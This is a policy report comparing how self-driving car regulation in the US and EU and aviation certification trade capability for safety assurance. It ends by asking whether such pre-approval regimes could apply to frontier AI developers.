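Tesla needed no permission to sell Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the United States, so regulators there have investigated it after it went on sale. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation covering 2.88 million cars, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. A year earlier the agency had begun investigating about 2.4 million cars after four crashes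 in poor visibility. In June 2026 the *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, stated that two investigations were still open, one into red lights and the other into a failure to warn the driver.

These counts do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the system made the same mistake and the driver corrected it, and many owners may never report an incident. It can also be hard to separate the driver's mistakes from the system's. In July 2026, National Transportation Safety Board investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden the system in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

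People also supervise badly when they have little to do. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) argues that more capable assistance makes drivers worse at supervising it. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and an alert driver misses 1% of these errors. Together they fail once in 100,000 hours. If the system improves to one error in 10,000 hours, but the driver relaxes and misses 20% of the errors, they fail once in 50,000 hours, or twice as often. These numbers are invented, and an improvement could just as easily outweigh the loss of attention, so better driving by the system is not enough evidence that the car is safer.

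Driver monitoring is supposed to prevent this decline. In September 2026, after 43 Tesla drivers had been filmed asleep, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether the company's monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

### How Tesla's system reached European roads

Europe regulates supervised systems through UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems. BMW became the first maker in Germany to gain approval under it for hands-off driving, in the iX3, which tracks the driver's eyes and can change lanes (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed broader rules that permit previously restricted features. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (ETSC, 2026) describes the rules as an opening for Level 2++ systems.

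Tesla's system seemed to go beyond even these broader rules, according to ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). Tesla argued that full compliance would make the system unsafe and unusable in many cases. It applied for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which covers new technology that is incompatible with existing requirements. The applicant must show at least an equivalent level of safety, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom.

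The Dutch authority, RDW, granted the exemption in April 2026 after examining the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads. The exemption is provisionally valid in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to grip it immediately, and sensors monitor their eyes. If a driver is repeatedly inattentive, the car temporarily disables the system. RDW considers this monitoring strict enough to make the system safer than other driver assistance systems.

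Tesla pressed RDW to scale back this review and objected to a €365,000 bill, according to emails obtained by Reuters and described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026).

The evidence for equivalent safety is also disputed. Tesla's *Article 39*, a public summary of its case, reports equal or better performance than manual driving. It compares crash rates on the same class of road and in the same period, but Tesla acknowledges that it can separate driving conditions only so finely. This matters because drivers can choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in heavy rain and then crash, the crash counts against manual driving. A Reuters investigation also found the evidence thinner than Tesla claims, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). RDW adds that the American and European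 versions are not comparable, which equally weakens the American investigations as evidence against the European product and American mileage as evidence for it.

EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to extend the approval to the whole Union. The extension needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). A rejection would cancel the national approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have given. Italy was the first large member state to give one (Loupia, *L’Italie autorise le FSD de Tesla avant le vote européen*, 2026). France, an early critic, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Two days earlier, the European Commission still wanted further safety changes (Jakobi,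 *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

Pressure from France, Germany and other countries has already changed the product. Drivers could originally set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla has cut this to 10%, so where the limit is 50 km/h, the highest setting has fallen from 75 to 55 km/h. Tesla also tightened the driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. These are small losses of capability, and they affect drivers who wanted to speed or look away. European buyers also got the system years after American buyers, though Tesla's own priorities caused some of that delay.

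Approval could change the limit for all makers, not just the one that built something outside the rules. Once the EU grants such an exemption, the Commission has to propose changing the rules to match, as ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out. In this case it would propose amendments to Regulation 171.

### What makers and buyers chose

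Since late 2023, companies in the United States have been free to sell both kinds of system. Mercedes offered one that the driver did not have to watch, but it worked only in slow traffic on a few highways. Tesla offered one that worked on almost any road, but the driver always had to watch it. Mercedes then replaced its product with something much closer to Tesla's. Makers therefore chose a wider range of use over stronger assurance, without any regulator pushing them to.

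It is harder to say what buyers wanted, because the two products differed in several ways. Drive Pilot was expensive, needed extra sensors and came only on luxury cars. A buyer who rejected it may have been willing to pay for assurance but seen little use in a system that switched off at 41 mph. The fairest test would be to offer customers the same driving ability in a well-assured version and a cheaper, less assured one, but nobody has done this.

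Drive Pilot, the assured system, also had a capability that Tesla's system lacked, which was letting drivers look away from the road, for example to watch a film in a traffic jam. Buyers gave up that benefit in exchange for help on many more roads. They might have chosen differently if Drive Pilot had worked at 130 km/h on every motorway, and Mercedes is evidently still betting that they would.

Costs and liability both give makers a reason to prefer supervised systems. A supervised system needs less evidence, can often do without lidar, and has a driver who shares or bears the blame for a crash. Even a company that expected its customers to value Level 3 would therefore have had reasons to sell them Level 2++. Buyers of the assured Level 3 system paid more and could use it on fewer roads. Some of the risk of the unassured Level 2++ system falls on pedestrians and other drivers, who had no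 part in the purchase.

### Waymo's limits

Robotaxis have no driver to take responsibility, so the companies that run them accept a different restriction and operate only in areas they have mapped and tested. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 and then added other cities one at a time. It can suspend the service during floods or severe storms. A taxi limited to one city is still useful because each passenger needs it for only one trip, but a private car with the same limit would be hard to sell.

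Waymo's delay in offering freeway rides is one of the better examples of a company accepting reduced capability. Its cars began carrying employees on Phoenix freeways without a driver in January 2024, but it did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Federal law did not require this delay, and Tesla was selling supervised driving on the same roads throughout.

The case is imperfect because some of the delay may have gone into improving the driving, not just gathering evidence about it. Waymo also had a strong commercial reason for caution. Its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco in 2023 and lost its California permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

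### How many miles are enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove their safety, in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the same statistics as the earlier calculation for aircraft, but counted miles instead of hours. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, its cars must drive this far without a death:

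N = ln 20 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

Passing this test would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring its death rate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Rates of less serious events can be measured over far fewer miles because those events are more common.

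| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. It estimated that they had roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and roughly 80% fewer crashes with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

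The mileage is enough to support the second figure. At the national rate, 127 million miles of human driving would result in about 98 reported injuries. A reduction of 80% would leave about 20, give or take about 9, which is far below 98. A small improvement would have taken much longer to detect.

The same distance shows very little about deaths. Human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 25% chance of recording none. At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by then, both apparently started by other road users. Two deaths are too few to compare with 1.4, and the comparison would also depend on whether to count crashes that the car could not have prevented.

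Waymo's cars covered about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, their total would pass 275 million miles around the end of 2026, and the fleet was still growing. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in the United States and China more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleets would cover 275 million miles in about eight months.

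Waymo's comparison should be read with caution because the company produced it, although it publishes its data and methods so that others can check them. The figures for human drivers depend on estimates of how many minor crashes people never report. Waymo has also changed its cars and software, so the early miles are weaker evidence about the current version. An average can hide specific faults too. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, a fault that no plausible injury total would have revealed.

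### Why this works for cars and not for aircraft

At 25 mph, 275 million miles takes 11 million hours. Demonstrating aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 3 billion hours, about 270 times as many. The safety of cars can be measured mainly because society tolerates a much higher death rate on the road. At the same speed, one death per 100 million miles is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would be far too high for a single failure condition on an airliner.

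Fleet size also matters. A hundred aeroplanes flying 3,000 hours a year would need 37 years to accumulate even the 11 million hours. A robotaxi company can build thousands of identical cars running the same software and collect data from every one. It also learns from minor collisions, which are frequent and rarely kill anybody. A serious failure of an airliner's flight controls may kill hundreds of people and ground the whole fleet.

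But robotaxi companies gather this evidence after their cars enter service. Waymo had not yet driven 127 million miles when it opened in Phoenix, so its first passengers and the people around them faced a risk that nobody had measured. The small ODD limited how many people faced it, and lower speeds limited the harm a mistake could do. A narrow ODD therefore makes the driving easier to get right and limits the damage while the company finds out how well its cars drive.

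### Rules for cars without drivers

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human. They also require audited safety management, credible testing, continuous monitoring in service and a safety data recorder (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

The rules set no general speed cap like the one in Regulation 157. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that they are based on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the chairs of the group that drafted them said they rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The maker will define where its car can drive and argue that it is safe there. This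 removes a fixed capability cost, but a maker with little evidence will still have to choose a small ODD, and authorities will have to judge many more arguments for themselves.

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement, which include the EU states, Japan and Britain, will recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United States, China and Canada voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition, and each will decide how to use them in its own law. China has already based a more detailed national regulation on the draft, while the American delegate said that the United States would publish the draft for public comment.

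United States federal law still has no standard for how well an automated car must drive. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and some states, including California, require permits. Older federal standards are an obstacle for many designs because they were written for cars with a human driver and specify parts such as mirrors and brake pedals. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that Amazon's Zoox had won approval for paid rides in robotaxis without human controls.

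Tesla took another route with the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It certified that the car meets every applicable federal standard and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. That day NHTSA opened an audit to examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition is based on three links to video footage, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

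## What aviation uses instead of learning, and when it relaxed its demands

Self-driving cars depend on trained networks because nobody has written rules by hand that can recognise a pedestrian or a badly parked lorry. An aircraft can fly itself while interpreting much less of its surroundings. GPS gives its position, databases hold the terrain and runways, and radar or radio signals can reveal other traffic. Engineers have therefore automated much of flying with conventional software. Where that software works as well as a network would, excluding networks doesn't reduce capability.

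### An aeroplane that lands itself

Garmin, an American avionics maker, sells a system called Autoland that lands a small aeroplane when the pilot cannot. The FAA first certified it in May 2020 for the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop, according to AIN's *Garmin Autoland Certified in Piper M600* (2020). A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it can also start by itself if it detects erratic flying, or after an automatic emergency descent, when the pilot does not respond.

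Autoland then picks an airport, avoids terrain and bad weather on the way, lands and brakes to a stop. It chooses the airport with algorithms that give different weights to factors such as distance, runway size and weather, as Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* describes. The choice takes about three-tenths of a second. The airport must have a GPS approach with sideways and vertical guidance, and thousands of American airports do.

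Engineers can inspect these rules and test the parts of the system separately. In Corporate Jet Investor's *The greatest achievement*, a Garmin representative describes certification as demonstrating each subsystem, such as the one that extends the flaps. Garmin also had to develop an automatic throttle for each type of aircraft. AVweb's *Garmin's Autoland* calls certification challenging and suggests that the 737 MAX crashes may have made the FAA more cautious.

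Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). A King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. Both pilots were conscious, but they left the system on and watched it because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped. The system wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

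More than 2,500 aircraft now carry Autoland, and this is still its only recorded real-world activation, as Daleo reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (2026). One success is very weak statistical evidence, since even a system with a 5% success rate could succeed on its first attempt. Most of the confidence in Autoland has to come from work done before certification.

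Autoland is rarely needed, which limits how often even an unreliable system could fail. But the system could also take over from a healthy pilot and then make a mistake.

Garmin's engineers told Plane & Pilot that they started from how pilots choose an airport. They did not attribute their choice of algorithms to certification, so Autoland is not evidence that Garmin turned down a better network. It is also unclear whether a better one was available. When the FAA and Daedalean flew their camera-based landing guidance in March 2021, ten months after Autoland's approval, it could not lock on to the right runway at an unfamiliar airport. A good camera system could still add abilities such as landing without GPS or noticing a lorry on the runway.

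### Why Reliable Robotics chose conventional software

The American company Reliable Robotics is much more explicit about its reasons. It is automating the Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane often used for cargo, to taxi, take off, fly and land without anyone touching the controls. The first version keeps a pilot on board, and a later one would move the pilot to a control centre on the ground.

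Robert Rose, the chief executive of Reliable Robotics, previously led the team that developed Tesla's first Autopilot, so he knows what learned vision can do. NBAA, the American business aviation association, quotes him as saying, "We don't use AI on the airplane." In The Vertical Space podcast episode *#56 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*, he describes the software as procedural logic made of conditional statements.

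Rose gives certification as the reason in a later interview, The Vertical Space's *#107 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*. In its first months, the company listed every problem an automated aircraft has to solve, with possible solutions to each. As it learned more about the regulations, it crossed out the solutions it could not certify. It ruled out neural networks that process camera or lidar data because there was no precedent or standard for showing that the training data met the rules. It settled on radar to detect other aircraft.

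The company may have taken longer to rule out learning than this account suggests. AIN reported a partnership with Daedalean when Reliable still hoped to finish certification by the end of 2022. But Rose says which designs the company rejected and that lack of assurance was the reason, and developers don't usually provide that kind of evidence.

Rose does not say that the rejected designs were better. Reliable wants its aircraft to land when the pilot can see nothing outside, and an ordinary camera would be of little use then. The company also wanted approval to fly anywhere in the 48 mainland states and Alaska, without special limits on routes. Car makers kept their networks and restricted where the car could drive itself, but Reliable gave up the networks instead of narrowing its range of use.

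Conventional software also lets Reliable use methods that the FAA already accepts. By Rose's count, about 27,000 pages of standards and guidance apply to the system, and 90 to 95% of the certification plan follows published material. The company adapted its landing requirements from those for large airliners. It had to propose a few standards itself, including one for how closely an aircraft must follow the yellow line on a taxiway.

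To show that automatic landing works, engineers simulate it in every foreseeable combination of wind, air density, loading and equipment failure within the approved limits. They then fly selected cases, such as the worst permitted crosswind, to check that the simulator matches the real aircraft. A few flights can support many simulated ones because wind and weight can be measured and have known ranges. Variation in camera images can't be reduced to quantities like these, so the same method would give much weaker evidence about a vision network.

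Rose criticizes companies that count flight hours instead. He says that 10,000 hours over the Mojave Desert in clear weather would prove nothing. That many hours without a failure would support a failure rate below about 3 per 10,000 hours, but only under those conditions.

Avoiding machine learning has not made certification quick for Reliable Robotics. In 2022 the company expected approval in the second half of 2023, according to AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology* (2022). In October 2026 Rose expected it in another 18 to 24 months, more than four years after the original target, as Dina reported in *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes* (2026). Rose puts flights without a pilot on board at least three years away. The delay shows that assuring a new kind of automation can take years even with conventional software,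 and a neural network would probably have taken longer.

Honeywell, a much larger avionics maker, gives a similar reason for its caution. In Honeywell Aerospace's *The Growing Use of AI in Aviation*, Jon Thorland, who directs its work on autonomy and AI, calls certification "a major gating factor" and says the company now asks what is certifiable rather than what is possible. He also says that some AI ideas fail because customers see no use for them. Honeywell is still researching AI for navigation without GPS and for digital assistants, but Thorland names no finished product that the company withheld.

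### Processors with their cores switched off

Aviation gave up performance for predictability more clearly in its choice of computers. In the mid-2000s, ordinary computers moved to chips with several cores, the parts of a chip that run programs, and chip makers gradually stopped developing powerful single-core models. Avionics companies bought the new chips but often switched off all but one core.

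They did this because of timing. If a flight-control program has to send a new command every 20 milliseconds, the developer has to show that its worst-case execution time, the longest it could ever take, is less than 20 milliseconds. An average of 6 milliseconds is not enough if the program occasionally takes 25.

On a chip with several active cores, that time also depends on what the other cores are doing. The cores usually share the path to memory and some of the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. A map-drawing program on one core can delay the flight-control program on another by using the memory first or pushing the flight-control program's data out of the cache. Engineers call this interference. Testing may miss the worst case, which might occur only when several programs need the memory at exactly the same moment.

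Suppose the flight-control program takes 6 milliseconds when it runs alone, including 2 milliseconds of memory access. If four cores take turns accessing memory, each access may have to wait for three others, so the 2 milliseconds can become 8 and the total 12. In that worst case, each core runs at half its normal speed, and the four together do only as much work as two cores at full speed. If memory access took 5 of the 6 milliseconds, the worst case would be 21 milliseconds, and four cores would then do only slightly more work than one at full speed.

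If n cores can slow each other down by a factor of s, together they can guarantee n/s times the work of a single core. When s is greater than n, one core can guarantee more work with the others switched off. Researchers have measured slowdowns well beyond that point. Valsan, Yun and Farshchi (2016) found that a program could take up to 21 times as long on an ordinary commercial chip, even when each core had its own part of the cache. Bechtel and Yun (2019) slowed a program by a factor of more than 300 on a popular embedded processor. Both teams wrote programs designed to cause as much interference as possible, so normal avionics software should slow down much less. But a developer who wants to use a lower figure has to show that the worse cases cannot occur.

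Regulators set out what they wanted in a 2016 position paper, CAST-32A. EASA turned it into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA published its version in 2024. The developer has to find how programs on different cores can interfere with each other, limit or prevent the interference, and show that every program still finishes on time. If the developer can show that the programs are effectively isolated, it may verify them separately. Otherwise it has to verify them running together, and a change to the map software may mean retesting the flight-control program. The guidance applies only when at least two cores are active, so a company could avoid this work by using only one core.

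In 2024 Collins Aerospace received the FAA's first equipment approval for a fully enabled multi-core processor, according to AviTrader's *Collins Aerospace secures first FAA approval for multi-core processor*. The chip runs a cockpit display for military and civil aircraft, and all its cores can work at the same time, on software at any assurance level. Collins advertises 75% more capability than a single-core processor, twelve times the data processing speed and 40% lower power consumption. The first two figures must measure different things, and neither isolates the gain from switching on the extra cores.

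This case meets the conditions for an accepted capability cost better than any of the neural networks discussed so far. Companies had already paid for the extra cores, but for years they did not use them because they could not show that the faster design would be predictable. The loss was easier to accept, however, because competitors faced the same demand for evidence, so nobody could gain an advantage in certified equipment by ignoring the problem. A company that needed more computing power could also install a second computer, though this added weight and expense. Once engineers found ways to control the interference, the industry started using the extra cores.

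### When safety equipment was too expensive to certify

The FAA decided that its assurance requirements for small aircraft were keeping out equipment that could save lives. Rose cites research that flying in small aircraft is 8 to 15 times as dangerous as driving the same distance. Many of these aircraft are decades old and have basic instruments. Better instruments existed, but makers had to recover the cost of certification from a small number of buyers. In 2016, Garmin sold an electronic flight instrument for about $1,200 to owners of amateur-built aircraft, which do not need certified equipment, and a version approved for ordinary light aircraft for about $2,150. The approved version's price included some installation parts, so certification does not explain the whole difference.

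The FAA had already relaxed its failure limits for small aeroplanes in 1999. It used much the same reasoning as for the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but started from the worse safety record of light aircraft. Small single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. The FAA assumed that a simple aeroplane has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which gives each a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

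| Type of small aeroplane | Limit for a catastrophic failure, per flight hour | DAL of the main system |
|---|---|---|
| One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb (2.7 tonnes) | 10⁻⁶ | C |
| Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁷ | C |
| Over 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁸ | B |
| Commuter aeroplane, up to 19 passengers | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The lightest aeroplanes are therefore allowed a catastrophic failure rate a thousand times that of an airliner. They carry fewer people, and the alternative is often a pilot flying in cloud with poor instruments. A function that needs DAL A on an airliner may need only DAL C on a light single-engine aeroplane. The draft standard for trained networks goes up to DAL C, so in principle a network could perform a more critical function on a light aeroplane than on an airliner. The FAA's AI roadmap includes among its principles the "safety continuum", the agency's policy of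 asking for less rigorous evidence on smaller aircraft.

Congress went further with the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013. It noted in the act that the average small American aeroplane was 40 years old, and blamed regulatory barriers for a lack of new designs. The act required the FAA to rewrite Part 23, the design rules for small aeroplanes. The new rules took effect in August 2017. They specify the results a design must achieve in place of many detailed design requirements, and let makers propose industry standards to show compliance. EASA made a similar change the same year.

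The FAA also made it easier to add equipment that the rules do not require. In 2014 it simplified the approval of angle-of-attack indicators, which warn pilots that the wing is close to losing lift. In 2016 it introduced a simpler process for other non-required safety-enhancing equipment. The aircraft is already legal to fly without such a device, so if the device stops working, the pilot is no worse off than before. This argument is weaker when the device gives a wrong reading, or when pilots come to rely on it and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

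The accident evidence is mixed. From 1999 the FAA's Capstone programme paid for GPS navigation and terrain and traffic displays in small commercial aircraft in south-west Alaska. Evaluators found that the accident rate of the equipped aircraft fell by about 47% between 2000 and 2004, though the programme also improved training and weather reporting. In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board compared recently built light aeroplanes that had electronic displays with similar ones that had traditional instruments. The first group had fewer accidents overall but a higher rate of fatal accidents. The displays may not have caused the difference, because owners of those aeroplanes tended to make longer trips and fly more often in cloud, but the study did not support the idea that better equipment automatically saves lives.

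The fatal accident rate for American general aviation, which covers most private flying, has fallen slightly since the early 2010s, from a little over one per 100,000 flight hours to about one. We can't judge from this whether the 2017 rules worked, because most of the aircraft flying were designed long before them. The reform had a plausible safety argument, but its effect on accidents is unproven.

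### What manufacturers, pilots and regulators want now

Manufacturers also want the rules for AI to be proportionate to risk. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, a 2026 statement from the main American trade group, argues that AI should not face stricter safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. The association wants regulators to judge the whole system instead of the model, start with low-risk uses, and add new rules only where existing ones leave a real gap.

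Equal requirements could mean equal failure rates or the same kind of evidence. A network can sometimes meet the first standard through measurement and monitoring, but it will usually fail the second because nobody can trace its weights to requirements. The association also prefers to judge the whole system, which conflicts with the position of EASA and the FAA. Both refuse to accept that a network is only one component as a reason to relax their demands.

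The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also wants AI to meet the same standards as other aviation systems, but it draws the opposite conclusion. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it says that systems whose reasoning people cannot follow are unsuitable for critical uses. It opposes giving AI even limited operational authority with current technology and wants people to remain the only decision-makers. Pilots have a financial interest in this position because they would lose work if aircraft needed fewer of them, but they also know from experience how hard it is to take over from automation that has gone wrong.

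Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems, which can select and carry out actions under supervision. If so, pilots will keep most of the authority they want for years to come, although the proposal already covers Level 2.

In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to streamline approvals of advanced technology and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems, with senior officials regularly reviewing progress (Ryan, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, 2026). If the agencies accept each other's findings, companies can avoid duplicate work without any loss of protection for passengers. Speeding up approvals by requiring less evidence would reduce assurance, and the announcement does not rule that out.

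### Who pays for assurance

Developers and their investors pay first. Reliable has raised more than $380 million in equity and has not yet certified its system, though the money also funds product development and a small cargo airline. Customers pay later through higher prices, or go without equipment that nobody can afford to certify. Pilots and passengers bear the risk of accidents that the missing equipment would have prevented, and people on the ground may be hurt if an approved system fails.

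Competitors selling the same kind of certified equipment must meet the same safety requirements, but their certification cost per aircraft varies widely with the number of systems they sell. If certification cost $50 million, a company that sold 2,500 systems would need to recover $20,000 from each, while one that sold 100 would need to recover $500,000. The first company to certify a new function also has to work out the method with the regulator. Rose's team spent years getting the FAA to agree to standards for automatic taxiing, and later applicants may benefit from the precedent. At an industry discussion that Honeywell Aerospace describes, one panellist complained that regulators still approve autonomy case by case and called for common, published rules.

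Adding assurance to a finished product can be even harder. Rose says that a major military drone maker struggled to get FAA certification because it had not designed its aircraft for it. Millions of flight hours could not replace records that trace each part of the design to a requirement. Certification can also benefit organisations that did not pay for it. According to Rose, the US Air Force likes to buy civil-certified technology because it can rely on the civil safety analysis.

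The Aerospace Industries Association warns against a "global race to the bottom" in which regions relax their rules to gain an advantage in AI. Its members have an interest in keeping the rules strict, since established companies already have certification departments and a newcomer would have to build one. But the warning also suggests that manufacturers do not expect restraint to last if their rivals can avoid it.

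Even within one country, companies can start from different positions. Reliable belongs to a federal programme that lets it fly cargo to small towns in New Mexico and Colorado before its system is certified. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Reliable's automated Caravan began operating at Albuquerque's main airport under the programme in October 2026. The flights are meant to give the FAA data for future standards. They also give Reliable operating experience that competitors outside the programme must get another way.

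## Whether the precedent carries over to frontier AI

Avionics companies left processor cores switched off, and Reliable Robotics ruled out neural networks, because they could not show that the more powerful design was safe. Some researchers and executives want governments to demand the same of frontier AI developers. Their argument has this form:

1. The aircraft and car industries gave up performance to obtain assurance.
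2. They did so for reasons that also hold for frontier AI.
3. Governments could therefore require AI developers to do the same.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices need rigorous certification, and they expect some AI systems to become at least as critical to safety. They want developers to be required to show that a system is safe if it exceeds a certain level of risk or capability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the paper, has argued this publicly for years. When developers say they can't meet such a requirement, he replies that this is no reason to drop it.

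In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly proposes regulating AI on the model of the FAA, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a release. He adds that the comparison may stop working, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear material that could be used in a weapon more than aeroplanes.

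Dalrymple and colleagues ask for more than the FAA does. Their "guaranteed safe" system has a specification, which describes mathematically what effects are acceptable, and a world model, which describes how the system's actions change its surroundings. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For a drone that must stay above 100 metres, the specification is the altitude limit and the world model is the equations of flight. Aviation regulators approve most software based on a disciplined process, without such a proof. Aviation is therefore a precedent for putting the burden of proof on developers, but a much weaker one for requiring a mathematical guarantee.

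Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that theory can make a technology safer, but it offers little evidence of restraint, because engineers kept building bridges while they worked out the theory.

Whether the reasons for limiting capability carry over to frontier AI depends on what made restraint possible in aviation and cars. An authority approves an aircraft before anyone buys it, and competitors must meet the same requirements. Engineers can specify what each function should do, and people can manage without functions that fail. Accidents are hard to hide, and airlines don't want to buy aircraft that are prone to crashing.

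### Approval before sale

The United States has no equivalent of type approval for AI models, but an executive order in June 2026 set up a framework under which companies can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considers the order a good basis for regulation but criticises the president for not making the framework mandatory. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

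A week later, the government used an existing power to direct Anthropic to stop foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models, as *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on 1 July. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

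On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

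| | EU type approval for cars | US arrangements for frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company take part? | Yes | No, though the government has forced a withdrawal |
| Who examines the product? | A technical service, for a national authority | The government, and auditors the companies hire |
| What standard applies? | Published regulations | An unpublished framework, and control standards due in January |
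| What happens if the product falls short? | The authority refuses approval | No published procedure |

The FAA leaves much of its checking to engineers employed by the manufacturers, but it approves those engineers, and they check the aircraft against its rules. AI auditors have no comparable rules to apply yet, which is a bigger weakness than being hired by the companies they audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

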